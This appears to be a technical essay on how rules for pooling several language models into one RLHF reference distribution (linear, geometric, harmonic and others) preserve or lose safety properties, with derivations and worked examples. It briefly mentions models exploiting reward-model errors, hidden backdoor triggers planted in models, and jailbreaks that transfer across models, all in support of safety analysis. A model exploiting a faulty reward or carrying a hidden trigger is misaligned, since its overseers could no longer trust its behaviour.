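# Pooling several language models into one reference distribution: which rule keeps their alignment properties

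## Reference models, penalties and the rules for pooling

Opinion pooling combines several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. It began as a way to merge the judgements of human experts, such as two forecasters who give different chances of rain. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the distributions now more often come from sensors, models or data sets. A language model is also a probability distribution, over pieces of text, so a developer can pool several of them with the same formulas.

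A pooled distribution can serve as a reference point in reinforcement learning. When developers train a language model by rewarding some of its responses, they usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference distribution, the *anchor*. The anchor is normally a single earlier model, but it could be a pool of several *source models*, combined by a *pooling rule*, the function that turns their distributions into one. The penalty is small for responses the anchor makes likely and large for responses it makes very unlikely. If a developer pools a scrupulous model with a reckless one, the pooling rule determines how much of each model's behavior the anchor keeps.

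### From tokens to responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one at random, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, a formula found in any textbook account such as Manning's *Definitions & background*. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

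$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

For pooling, this distribution is all that matters about a model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a language model as a probability distribution over strings. The probability of a string falls quickly with its length. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. But exact zeros are rare, because models usually leave every token in the vocabulary some probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out. So "the model never says this" nearly always means that the model says it with some tiny probability, and the size of that probability will matter.

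### The penalty and its solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for a penalty, which is that a language model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds two more dangers, that the model's language may become unnatural and that it may lose abilities it had before.

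The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is large where $P$ puts mass that $Q$ does not, and it is asymmetric. If training raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.001 in the anchor to 0.5, leaving everything else in proportion, the usual penalty, KL(trained model‖anchor), is 2.76 nats. If training instead cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.001, this penalty, known as the *reverse* penalty, is only 0.69 nats. It is therefore much larger for gaining a behaviour the anchor rarely shows than for losing one it often shows. Under the *forward* penalty, KL(anchor‖trained model), the two figures are swapped.

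Write $a(y\mid x)$ for the anchor, $\pi$ for the model in training and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Training with the reverse penalty aims at

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,a(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the inverse strength of the penalty. (Many authors write $\beta$ for $1/\gamma$.) The problem has an exact answer:

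$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;a(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\gamma\, r(x,y)\big).$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert aptly calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". It multiplies each response's anchor probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A response with an anchor probability of one in a million needs a $\gamma r$ about 13.8 higher than that of all the others to reach even odds. A response with an anchor probability of zero never appears, however large its reward.

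The forward penalty also has a solution. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives it as $a(y\mid x)$ divided by $\gamma(\tilde Z(x)-r(x,y))$, where $\tilde Z(x)$ is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward appears in the denominator rather than in an exponential.

These formulas describe the optimum, which a real training run only approximates. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so software estimates the divergence from samples. For each token the model has just produced, it subtracts the log-probability under the anchor from the log-probability under the model. Small choices in how this is done can damage training. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and varied the estimator and the place where it enters the calculation. A configuration can give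 an unbiased estimate of the divergence and still produce biased gradients. One such configuration made training collapse and another made it unstable, while the only one with unbiased gradients was stable and gave better models. Any prediction based on the exponential solution, including every prediction about pooled anchors, describes the optimum, so the trained model can differ from it.

The penalty is also less common than it was. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models dropped it, that GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and coauthors found that a small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward, and left it out. When a program can check the answer, there is less reward-model error to exploit. The penalty matters most when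 the reward is a learned estimate of what people want, as it is in much of alignment training.

### Why anyone would want several source models

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* argues that a single reference model narrows the range of knowledge and style, passes on its own quirks and deficiencies, and leaves many other pre-trained models unused. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) argue for using several models on safety grounds. It may be infeasible to certify that one particular model is safe. It may be more realistic to expect that some fraction of independently developed models is safe, without knowing which, much as engineers rely on replicated servers without knowing which one will fail. An attacker would then have to plant the same hidden trigger in several models instead of one.

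Pooling can reduce a flaw that one source has and the others lack, but a flaw common to all of them passes into the anchor. The method therefore depends on the sources having different flaws, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on one collection of benchmark results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though leaked answers may account for part of that. Both studies measured mistakes of fact and prediction, and unsafe conduct might be more or less correlated. Kalai and colleagues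 concede that some "jailbreaks", prompts that talk a model out of its restraints, work on many models at once.

Current training methods do use several models at once, but mostly without pooling them. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and is penalised by its reverse KL divergence from a teacher. The multi-teacher version, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, sends each query to the one teacher that specialises in its domain. *Open-MOPD* (2026) had three teachers score the same tokens and found that they seldom disagreed much. The gap between their highest and lowest log-probabilities reached 0.83 nats, a probability ratio of about 2.3, in only 1% of tokens. Where the gap was at most one nat, one variant replaced the chosen teacher's log-probability with the average of all three, which is in effect a geometric pool applied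 token by token. All the rules below give nearly the same anchor when the sources agree this closely, and they differ on the rare outputs where the sources are far apart.

### Five rules

Let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the source distributions for a given prompt, and let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be weights that sum to one. $Z$ stands each time for the constant that makes the result sum to one. The rules are:

- linear pool: $\;\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$
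- geometric pool: $\;\frac1Z\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}$
- harmonic pool: $\;\frac1Z\big(\sum_k w_k/p_k(y)\big)^{-1}$
- minimum pool: $\;\frac1Z\min_k p_k(y)$
- median pool: $\;\frac1Z\,\mathrm{median}_k\,p_k(y)$

All except the median belong to one family, the power means, with a single exponent $\tau$:

$$\frac1Z\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

Setting $\tau=1$ gives the linear pool and $\tau=-1$ the harmonic one. The geometric pool is the limit as $\tau$ approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as $\tau$ goes to minus infinity. Koliander and colleagues call these Hölder pools; Chan and colleagues derive them as the distributions closest to the sources under different divergences. When $\tau$ is above 0, the pool gives an output zero probability only if every source does, but when $\tau$ is 0 or below, one source giving it zero is enough. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic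 Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this exclusion by a single source a veto when describing the geometric pool.

The median is not in the family because it depends on rank. Making an extreme source more extreme leaves the median unchanged, apart from rescaling. Kalai and colleagues start with the median, then move to a related rule, the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities, and use it in a procedure that can also return no answer.

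For example, a user might ask for the dose of an obscure drug, with only three possible responses: refer the user to a pharmacist, admit to not knowing, or invent a dose. Source A gives these responses probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and source B gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. The table below shows the pools with equal weights. The last column shows how large a reward advantage, multiplied by $\gamma$, would make the trained model invent a dose half the time if a faulty reward model scored that response higher than the other two.

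| Rule | τ | Refer to pharmacist | Admit not knowing | Invent a dose | γ × reward advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.10 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.781 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 2.10 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.927 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 3.28 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 3.93 |
| Median | none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.10 |

As $\tau$ falls, probability mass moves to the response that is likely under both sources, and the faulty reward must be larger to have the same effect. But the honest admission loses probability exactly as fast as the invention, because the rules use only the probabilities, and the two responses have the same probabilities with the sources swapped.

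The median has no advantage over the equal-weight linear pool in the table because there are only two sources, and the median of two numbers is by convention their midpoint. With a third source that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the median pool becomes 0.962, 0.019 and 0.019, while the equal-weight linear pool still gives the invented dose a probability of 0.17.

People often call the geometric pool a "product of experts", which causes confusion because the plain product takes no roots. It gives each source a weight of one, so the result is more extreme. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, take two reports of 0.3 and 0.8 on the same yes/no question. The average is 0.55 and the geometric pool is 0.57, while the plain product, rescaled, is 0.63. Multiplying is right if the two reports come from independent evidence and start from the same prior of one half.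 If both reports repeat the same evidence, multiplying counts it twice.

Real models can be pooled over whole responses or over next tokens. Summing over all possible strings to find $Z$ is infeasible, so most systems combine the next-token probabilities and rescale at every step, which gives a different distribution from pooling whole responses. Chan and colleagues gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and took the product of the two distributions both ways, over 200 completions. They then compared each product with GPT-2's distribution for a single prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product. The token-by-token product favoured bland openings that suit both prompts, so it led to "a great guy", while the whole-string product favoured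 Carl Sagan.

A pooled distribution is easier to use as an anchor in training than to sample from. Training only has to score responses that the model has already produced, and for a given prompt the log normalizer $\log Z$ shifts the objective by the same amount whatever the model does. A developer can therefore score a finished response under each source and combine the scores without computing $Z$.

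### What a distribution can keep

A pooling rule works on probabilities, so to ask which rule keeps alignment, we need to define alignment as a property of a distribution. It can be an *absence* of unsafe responses, meaning that $P(U\mid x)\le\varepsilon$ for some set $U$ of unsafe responses. Kalai and colleagues define risk as the probability of an unsafe set, and their guarantee covers every such set at once, so nobody has to specify which responses are unsafe. Alignment can also be a *presence* of good responses, meaning that $P(G\mid x)\ge 1-\delta$ for some set $G$ of good responses. A refusal is the obvious example, and an honest "I don't know" is another. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes aligned models as ones that follow instructions across many tasks while refusing requests that violate their developers' policies.

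The two are logically interchangeable, since the absence of $U$ is the presence of everything else, but "everything else" is enormous and $G$ is small. In the drug example, the minimum pool almost eliminates the invented dose, but it also removes nearly all of source A's readiness to admit ignorance. That pool suits someone who cares only that the model does not make up doses, but not someone who wants it to admit what it doesn't know. The reverse penalty adds its own bias, because it only lightly penalizes dropping a behaviour the anchor has.

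Responses that a model seems never to give are usually just rare, and often less rare than a quick test suggests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. At a million queries a day, even a probability of one in a million means about one harmful response daily. So what matters about a pool is how it changes probabilities like $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$, since exact zeros hardly ever come up.

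### Four axioms

Statisticians have long compared pooling rules by the formal properties, or axioms, that they satisfy. Tammet and colleagues give a fair warning that the axioms describe the rules but do not settle which rule is right for a given way of producing the reports. But we can use them to state precisely what pooling can lose. Here, $P_k(A)$ is the probability that source $k$ gives to an event $A$, which is any set of responses, and $P(A)$ is the pooled probability.

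*Unanimity* requires that if $p_1=\dots=p_K=p$, the pool is also $p$. This is a weak condition because real models are never identical. More useful versions apply to one event at a time. Zero preservation requires that $P(A)=0$ whenever every $P_k(A)=0$. A stronger version preserves any shared upper bound, so that if $P_k(A)\le\varepsilon$ for every source, then $P(A)\le\varepsilon$. A developer would want this last version for absence properties.

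*Eventwise independence* requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities the sources give that event:

$$P(A)=h\big(P_1(A),\dots,P_K(A)\big),$$

with the same function $h$ for every event. Suppose two sources refuse a request with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. A refusal can take hundreds of wordings, and under this axiom it makes no difference whether the two sources favour the same ones. Koliander and colleagues call it the strong setwise function property. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, know it as the marginalization property, because it lets one add up the wordings before or after pooling.

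*Independence preservation* requires that, for any two events $A$ and $B$, if $P_k(A\cap B)=P_k(A)\,P_k(B)$ for every source $k$, then $P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B)$. For example, if in every source model the chance of a factual error is the same whether or not the response opens with a greeting, the same should be true in the pool. Pennock and Wellman think the full axiom may be too strong, since it also preserves coincidental independences between contrived combinations of events, and they define weaker versions that cover only the basic events in a model.

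*External Bayesianity* is about new evidence. To update a distribution on evidence with likelihood $\ell(y)\ge 0$, one multiplies and rescales:

$$p^{(\ell)}(y)=\frac{\ell(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}\ell(y')\,p(y')}.$$

The axiom requires that updating every source on the same $\ell$ and then pooling give the same distribution as pooling first and updating once. When $\ell(y)=\exp(\gamma\,r(x,y))$, this update is exactly the tilt that turns an anchor into the ideal trained model under the penalty.

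## The case for the linear pool

The linear pool has the simplest formula of the five rules. Among rules that always return a proper probability distribution, it is the only one that satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, credits this theorem to McConway in 1981 and Wagner in 1982. McConway showed that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any pool with the marginalization property must be a weighted average.

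### Why additivity forces a weighted average

Divide the possible responses to a prompt into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Source $k$ gives refusals probability $a_k$ and partial answers probability $b_k$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the lists of these numbers across all the sources. Under eventwise independence the pooled probability of a refusal is $h(a)$ and that of a partial answer is $h(b)$. "Anything short of a full answer" is also an event, and its pooled probability is $h(a+b)$. The probabilities of exclusive events add up, so

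$$h(a+b)=h(a)+h(b).$$

The sources could have any distributions, so this must hold for every $a$ and $b$ with $a_k+b_k\le 1$. Scaling $a$ by a rational number therefore scales $h$ by the same number. Since $h$ is never negative, it cannot fall when one of its arguments rises, so the scaling rule also holds for irrational numbers. Hence $h(a)=\sum_k w_k a_k$ with non-negative weights. Every source assigns probability 1 to the set of all responses, and the pool must too, so the weights sum to one.

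The argument relies on the outcomes being full answers, which leaves $a$ and $b$ free to vary separately. With only two outcomes, $b_k$ is always $1-a_k$, and the one remaining constraint is $h(a)+h(1-a)=1$, which the geometric pool also satisfies. The two-outcome case could matter for a classifier that only returns "safe" or "unsafe", but a language model has far more than three possible responses.

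Unanimity needed no separate assumption in this argument because $h$ was the same function for every event. Koliander and colleagues also treat a weaker axiom that lets the function differ from event to event. This axiom allows one more kind of rule, a weighted average that includes a fixed extra distribution that doesn't depend on the sources. Requiring unanimity excludes such rules, though a developer might want one, for example to give a standard refusal a guaranteed 10% of the anchor.

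*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example in which the geometric pool's probability for an event depends on how finely the other outcomes are divided. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. Their linear pool gives no rain a probability of 1/2 however the rain is divided. Their geometric pool gives it 1/2 if the outcomes are just "rain" and "no rain", but about 0.51 if heavy and light rain count separately. Similarly, the refusal rate of a geometric anchor depends on whether the sources word their refusals alike.

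### What a developer can compute

Suppose a developer tests three source models on the same prompts and finds unsafe response rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The equal-weight linear pool has a rate of 1.2%. If the developer cuts the third model's weight to 0.1 and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the rate is 0.57%. No other pooling rule in the power-mean family lets the developer calculate the pool's rate from only the models' rates and weights, because the result also depends on which unsafe responses each model gives and how the models distribute probability among the safe ones.

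The calculation requires neither the models' probabilities nor samples from the pool. It also works for a category of harm defined a year later, as long as the sources are still available to test. The linear pool also preserves any upper bound the sources share, because an average never exceeds its largest term, so if every source's rate is below 3%, the anchor's rate is too.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, derive a version of this for single tokens. If a safety-trained teacher has weight $w$ and gives an unsafe token probability $s$, while no other teacher gives it more than $u$, the pooled probability is at most $(1-w)u+ws$. They present this as a property of a broad class of pooling rules that includes geometric means. But the proof assumes that the pool is a weighted average, so it covers only the linear pool. The geometric pool can easily exceed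 the bound, because rescaling can raise an output's probability above its value in every source. Even for the linear pool the result is modest, since a perfectly safe teacher with a third of the weight removes at most a third of the unsafe probability.

All of this holds for a linear pool over whole responses, but it fails if one averages next-token probabilities with fixed weights. Suppose source A always refuses and opens with an apology 90% of the time, while source B always complies and opens with an apology 10% of the time. Responses that apologise and then comply make up 0% of A's output and 10% of B's, so they make up 5% of an equal-weight pool of whole responses. Averaging token by token with equal weights produces an apology half the time and then compliance half the time, so 25% of responses apologise and then comply, which is more than in either source.

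Updating the weights at each step fixes this. Each source's new weight is its starting weight times the probability the source gave to the text so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. After an apology, A has 90% of the weight and B has 10%, and the rate is 5% again. In training, scoring finished responses avoids the problem.

### The mixture as a prediction

The Bayesian argument begins with ignorance about which source is right. Let $M$ be the unknown identity of the correct model, and let the weight $w_k$ be one's probability that it is source $k$. By the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown, the probability of a response $y$ is

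$$P(y)=\sum_k P(M=k)\,P(y\mid M=k)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y),$$

which is the linear pool. Koliander and colleagues point out that this is the same formula as in Bayesian model averaging, where the weights are the posterior probabilities of the models. If exactly one source is right and the weights are one's real credences, there is nothing left to argue about. Any other rule misstates one's own expectations.

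The mixture is also a safe predictor. It gives every response at least $w_k$ times its probability under source $k$, so if source $k$ is the best source, the mixture's logarithmic loss is at most $\log(1/w_k)$ higher. With three equally weighted sources, that is 1.10 nats for the entire response, regardless of its length.

That condition often fails, because no source is simply right and each has part of the evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, a statistical analysis of pooled predictions, proves that any arithmetic mean that gives fixed weight to two or more different predictions distorts the forecasters' information and is under-confident. In *On the accuracy of group credences*, Pettigrew (2016) gives the example of two historians who each find one of a pair of documents that would jointly prove a controversial theory. Neither knows about the other's find, so both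 think the theory unlikely. The average of their opinions is also low, although together they have the proof. Pettigrew distinguishes a summary of the group's opinions from a summary of what the group could know if its members talked, and he defends linear pooling only for the first. An anchor looks more like the first, since it is meant to record how the sources behave, not to work out something that none of them knew.

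Pettigrew's own argument for linear pooling rests on accuracy and does not assume that one source is right. A scoring rule can measure inaccuracy by penalising a probability $x$ by $(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and by $x^2$ if it doesn't. This rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that each person expects their own probability to receive a lower penalty than any other. In Pettigrew's example, three climate scientists put the chance of a certain rise in sea level at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. All three expect 0.2 to be more accurate than a group figure of 0.1, but there is no figure that all three expect to be more accurate than 0.3.

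The theorem generalises this to whole distributions and to every continuous, strictly proper score of this additive kind. For any pool that is not a weighted average of the sources, some weighted average has a lower expected penalty under every source, while any change to a weighted average makes it worse under at least one source. The proof treats the extra expected penalty as a kind of distance. The weighted averages make up the region between the sources, and for any point outside that region, some point in it is closer to every source.

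In the drug example from the previous section, the linear pool's expected penalty under the quadratic score, summed over the three responses, exceeds source A's own by 0.115. The geometric pool's exceeds it by 0.234. The figures for source B are identical, so for both sources the linear pool's excess penalty is about half the geometric pool's.

Pettigrew gets from the theorem to a pooling rule by adding the premise that a set of probabilities cannot be the group's view if every member expects some other set to be more accurate. This is reasonable for a committee, which answers to its members, but an anchor serves its developer, who may have good reasons to overrule the sources even when they all agree. A quadratic score also weights errors about harmless and dangerous responses equally, which a developer who cares about safety does not. Response probabilities are also only loosely beliefs,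 since a model that refuses 90% of the time is not necessarily 90% confident that refusing is right. The accuracy argument fits best when the sources are rival predictions of what a good model would do.

*Why Average When You Can Stack?* (Kinney, 2022) accepts accuracy as the goal but still objects to linear pooling. It argues that one should combine the underlying statistical models where possible, instead of averaging the credences they produce. Pettigrew's theorem does not rule out better information from elsewhere. It also does not constrain the weights, so a linear pool that puts all its weight on the worst source still satisfies it.

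### Coverage, and two different penalties

If source $k$ gives a response $y$ with probability $p_k(y)$, the linear pool gives it with probability at least $w_k p_k(y)$. For example, if only one of three equally weighted models tends to give an honest "I don't know", the pool gives that answer with at least a third of that model's probability.

The forward penalty leads to the linear pool by itself. Suppose a developer never thinks about pooling and simply penalises the trained model $\pi$ for its forward divergence from each source, with weights $w_k$. Write $m=\sum_k w_k p_k$ for the linear pool and $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ for the entropy of a distribution. Expanding each divergence gives

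$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\|\pi)=\sum_k w_k\sum_y p_k(y)\log p_k(y)-\sum_y m(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The first term on the right is $-\sum_k w_k H(p_k)$. The second is $\mathrm{KL}(m\|\pi)+H(m)$. Therefore

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(m\|\pi)+\Big[H(m)-\sum_k w_k H(p_k)\Big].$$

The bracket does not contain $\pi$, so training cannot change it. The penalties toward each source therefore add up to a single penalty toward the linear pool plus a constant. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses this identity to obtain the forward solution with $m$ as the anchor. In the drug example the constant is 0.30 nats, which measures the disagreement between the two sources and which no model can avoid. Flouro and Chadwick recommend distilling from the mixture over matching each teacher separately, partly because the mixture's loss is lower and they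 expect faster convergence. But with equal weights in both losses, the losses differ by exactly the bracketed constant, so their exact gradients are the same.

A developer can also use the linear pool with the usual reverse penalty, since the exponential solution works for any anchor. The choice of penalty is separate from the choice of pool, and it changes the trained model. Suppose the anchor is the linear pool from the drug example and a faulty reward model favours the invented dose by $\gamma r=10$. Under the reverse penalty, the ideal trained model invents a dose 99.99% of the time and admits ignorance 0.0045% of the time. Under the forward penalty, the figures are 92.7% and 2.4%. Neither model is fit for use, but the second admits ignorance about 500 times as often. In general, if $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, the forward penalty leaves every response at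 least $1/(1+\gamma\Delta)$ of its anchor probability, while the reverse penalty guarantees only $e^{-\gamma\Delta}$.

The drawback of the forward penalty is that it is lenient toward new behaviours. An output with an anchor probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of only about $\gamma r=2$ to reach even odds, compared with 13.8 under the reverse penalty. So the forward derivation supports the linear pool if the goal is to keep good behaviours present, but the penalty does almost nothing to keep unsafe ones absent, whichever pool is used.

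With the reverse penalty, the linear pool's coverage limits the penalty for copying any one source. Because $m(y)\ge w_k p_k(y)$, a model that copies source $k$ exactly incurs a penalty of at most $\log(1/w_k)$ nats per response, again 1.10 for three equally weighted sources. This low limit applies whether the model copies a careful source or a reckless one.

### Is it only a random draw?

One can sample from a linear pool by choosing a source at random, with the weights as probabilities, and having that source write the whole response. Critics argue that the pool is therefore not a compromise. A mixture of a scrupulous model and a reckless one is scrupulous on some occasions and reckless on others, and they say nobody would deploy a product that chose between the two at random. The random choice also makes features that are unrelated within each source correlated in the mixture when both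 features indicate which source was chosen.

Defenders can reply that the weighted average constrains the result and that the draw is only one way of producing it. Pettigrew insists that the weights need no natural interpretation, and that nobody has to reach the group's probabilities by averaging. The pool is also not a dictatorship as Elkin and Pettigrew define it, which is a rule that gives one source all the weight. In a true mixture, every source with positive weight affects every probability. In addition, no one draws from the anchor in training. The reward tilts it, which moves weight toward the sources whose responses score well. This shift in weight is also why the linear pool fails the updating axiom.

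This reply works well if the anchor is a forecast, because someone who has no idea which of two models is the good one should expect each one's behaviour half the time. But it leaves the most important safety problem unsolved. If one source in three would explain how to make a nerve agent, the anchor gives that explanation about a third of its probability in that source, and only a reward model that detects the danger lowers it further.

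## The case for the geometric pool

The usual reverse penalties toward several source models add up to one penalty toward their geometric pool, while forward penalties add up to one toward their linear pool. A developer who applies the standard penalty to several models at once is therefore already using their geometric pool as the anchor.

### From several penalties to one

Suppose a developer penalises the trained model $\pi$ for its reverse divergence from each source, with weights $w_k$. The same $\log\pi(y)$ appears in every term, and the weights sum to one, so

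$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_k)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\log\pi(y)-\sum_k w_k\log p_k(y)\Big]=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}}.$$

The denominator is the weighted geometric mean of the source probabilities. It usually sums to less than one over all responses, so it is not yet a distribution. Write

$$F=\sum_y\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k},\qquad g(y)=\frac1F\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

Here $g$ is the geometric pool. Replacing the denominator by $F\,g(y)$ gives

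$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_k)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|g)-\log F.$$

$F$ does not depend on $\pi$, so training cannot change it. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves this identity as a lemma and uses it to derive the exact optimum, $g(y)\exp(\gamma r(x,y))$ rescaled to sum to one. This is the familiar reward tilt with $g$ as the reference distribution.

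The penalty for a finished response is easy to compute, as $\log\pi(y)$ minus the weighted average of the sources' log-probabilities. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a program can take the weighted average across sources at each token and add these up to get exactly the average for the whole response. It must not rescale the averaged distribution at each token, because that would produce the token-by-token pool, which favoured "a great guy" over Carl Sagan.

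The combined penalty is always at least as large as a reverse penalty toward the linear pool with the same weights, because the KL divergence is convex. In the drug example, the combined penalty for a model that copies source A exactly is 0.93 nats, compared with 0.30 nats for a penalty toward the linear pool. The linear pool also caps the penalty for copying a source, whereas the combined penalty keeps rising as the other sources assign lower probability to the copied behaviour.

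### What F measures

A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so summing over responses gives $F\le\sum_y\sum_k w_k p_k(y)=1$, with equality only if all the sources are identical. If no response has positive probability under every source, then $F=0$ and the geometric pool does not exist. $F$ measures overlap, or how much probability the sources place on the same responses.

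In the drug example, $F=0.50+0.07+0.07=0.64$, and $-\log F$ is 0.45 nats. This is the lowest average reverse divergence from the two sources that any model can reach, and only the geometric pool reaches it.

The overlap between two models shrinks as responses get longer. If two models had an overlap of 0.99 at every token, whatever text came before, their overlap $F$ over responses of 200 tokens would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. Dividing by $F$ would make every response about 7.5 times as likely as the geometric mean of its source probabilities, which can inflate rare responses that the sources share.

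$F$ drops out of training, but a developer may still want to know it because a low value means the sources disagree on that prompt. With two equally weighted sources, the developer can estimate $F$ by drawing responses from the first and averaging $\sqrt{p_2(y)/p_1(y)}$. Long responses require many samples, because a few can dominate the average.

### The harmonic surrogate

Before the exact solution appeared, Le, Tran and colleagues proposed an approximate one in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. They started from the same sum of reverse KL penalties but judged that having several KL terms made an exact solution too difficult. Their method, MRPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

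Le and colleagues replace the penalty with a larger one that is easier to solve. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_k(y)}\;\le\;\log\sum_k w_k\frac{\pi(y)}{p_k(y)}=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\big(\sum_k w_k/p_k(y)\big)^{-1}}.$$

The last denominator is the weighted harmonic mean of the source probabilities. Because a larger penalty lowers the objective, MRPO maximises a lower bound on the original objective. Its solution is the reward tilt of the harmonic pool.

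The bound is tight where the sources agree and loose where they disagree, and disagreement is the reason for pooling. If a response has probability 0.49 under one source and one in a million under the other, its geometric mean is $7\times10^{-4}$ and its harmonic mean is $2\times10^{-6}$. Before rescaling, the surrogate makes this response 350 times less likely than the geometric pool does, so the response would need about 5.9 more units of $\gamma r$ to make up the difference. A developer might want that much caution, but in MRPO it is a by-product of the inequality. DPO does not need the approximation either, because its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so $F$ cancels and the sources' averaged log-probabilities are enough.

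A follow-up, *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), warns that MRPO's pooled reference may become numerically unstable and says its performance with more than two references is untested. But Le and colleagues report gains with three. Because models with different architectures, training data and tokenizers can give the same response very different probabilities, they clip the log-probability under every other source to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its value under the model that training starts from. This steadies training, but it makes the starting model the standard for all the other sources. In their main comparisons, $\epsilon$ is about 0.05 for each response of a typical pair. For a response with a log-probability of −71, which is ordinary at 200 tokens, the clipped probability under any other source can differ from the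 starting model's by at most a factor of about 35.

### Convergence rates

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds how far a model trained on a learned reward falls short of one trained on the true reward. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of $n$ pairs of responses generated by the anchor. Under the reverse penalty, the bound is of order $1/n$ for reward minus penalty and $1/\sqrt n$ for reward alone. Under the forward penalty, both bounds are of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the one for reward alone holds only if $\gamma$ grows in step with $n$.

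These rates are a reason to choose the reverse penalty, but not the geometric pool. The $1/n$ proof uses the exponential form of the solution, which holds for any anchor, so a linear pool under the reverse penalty gets the same rate.

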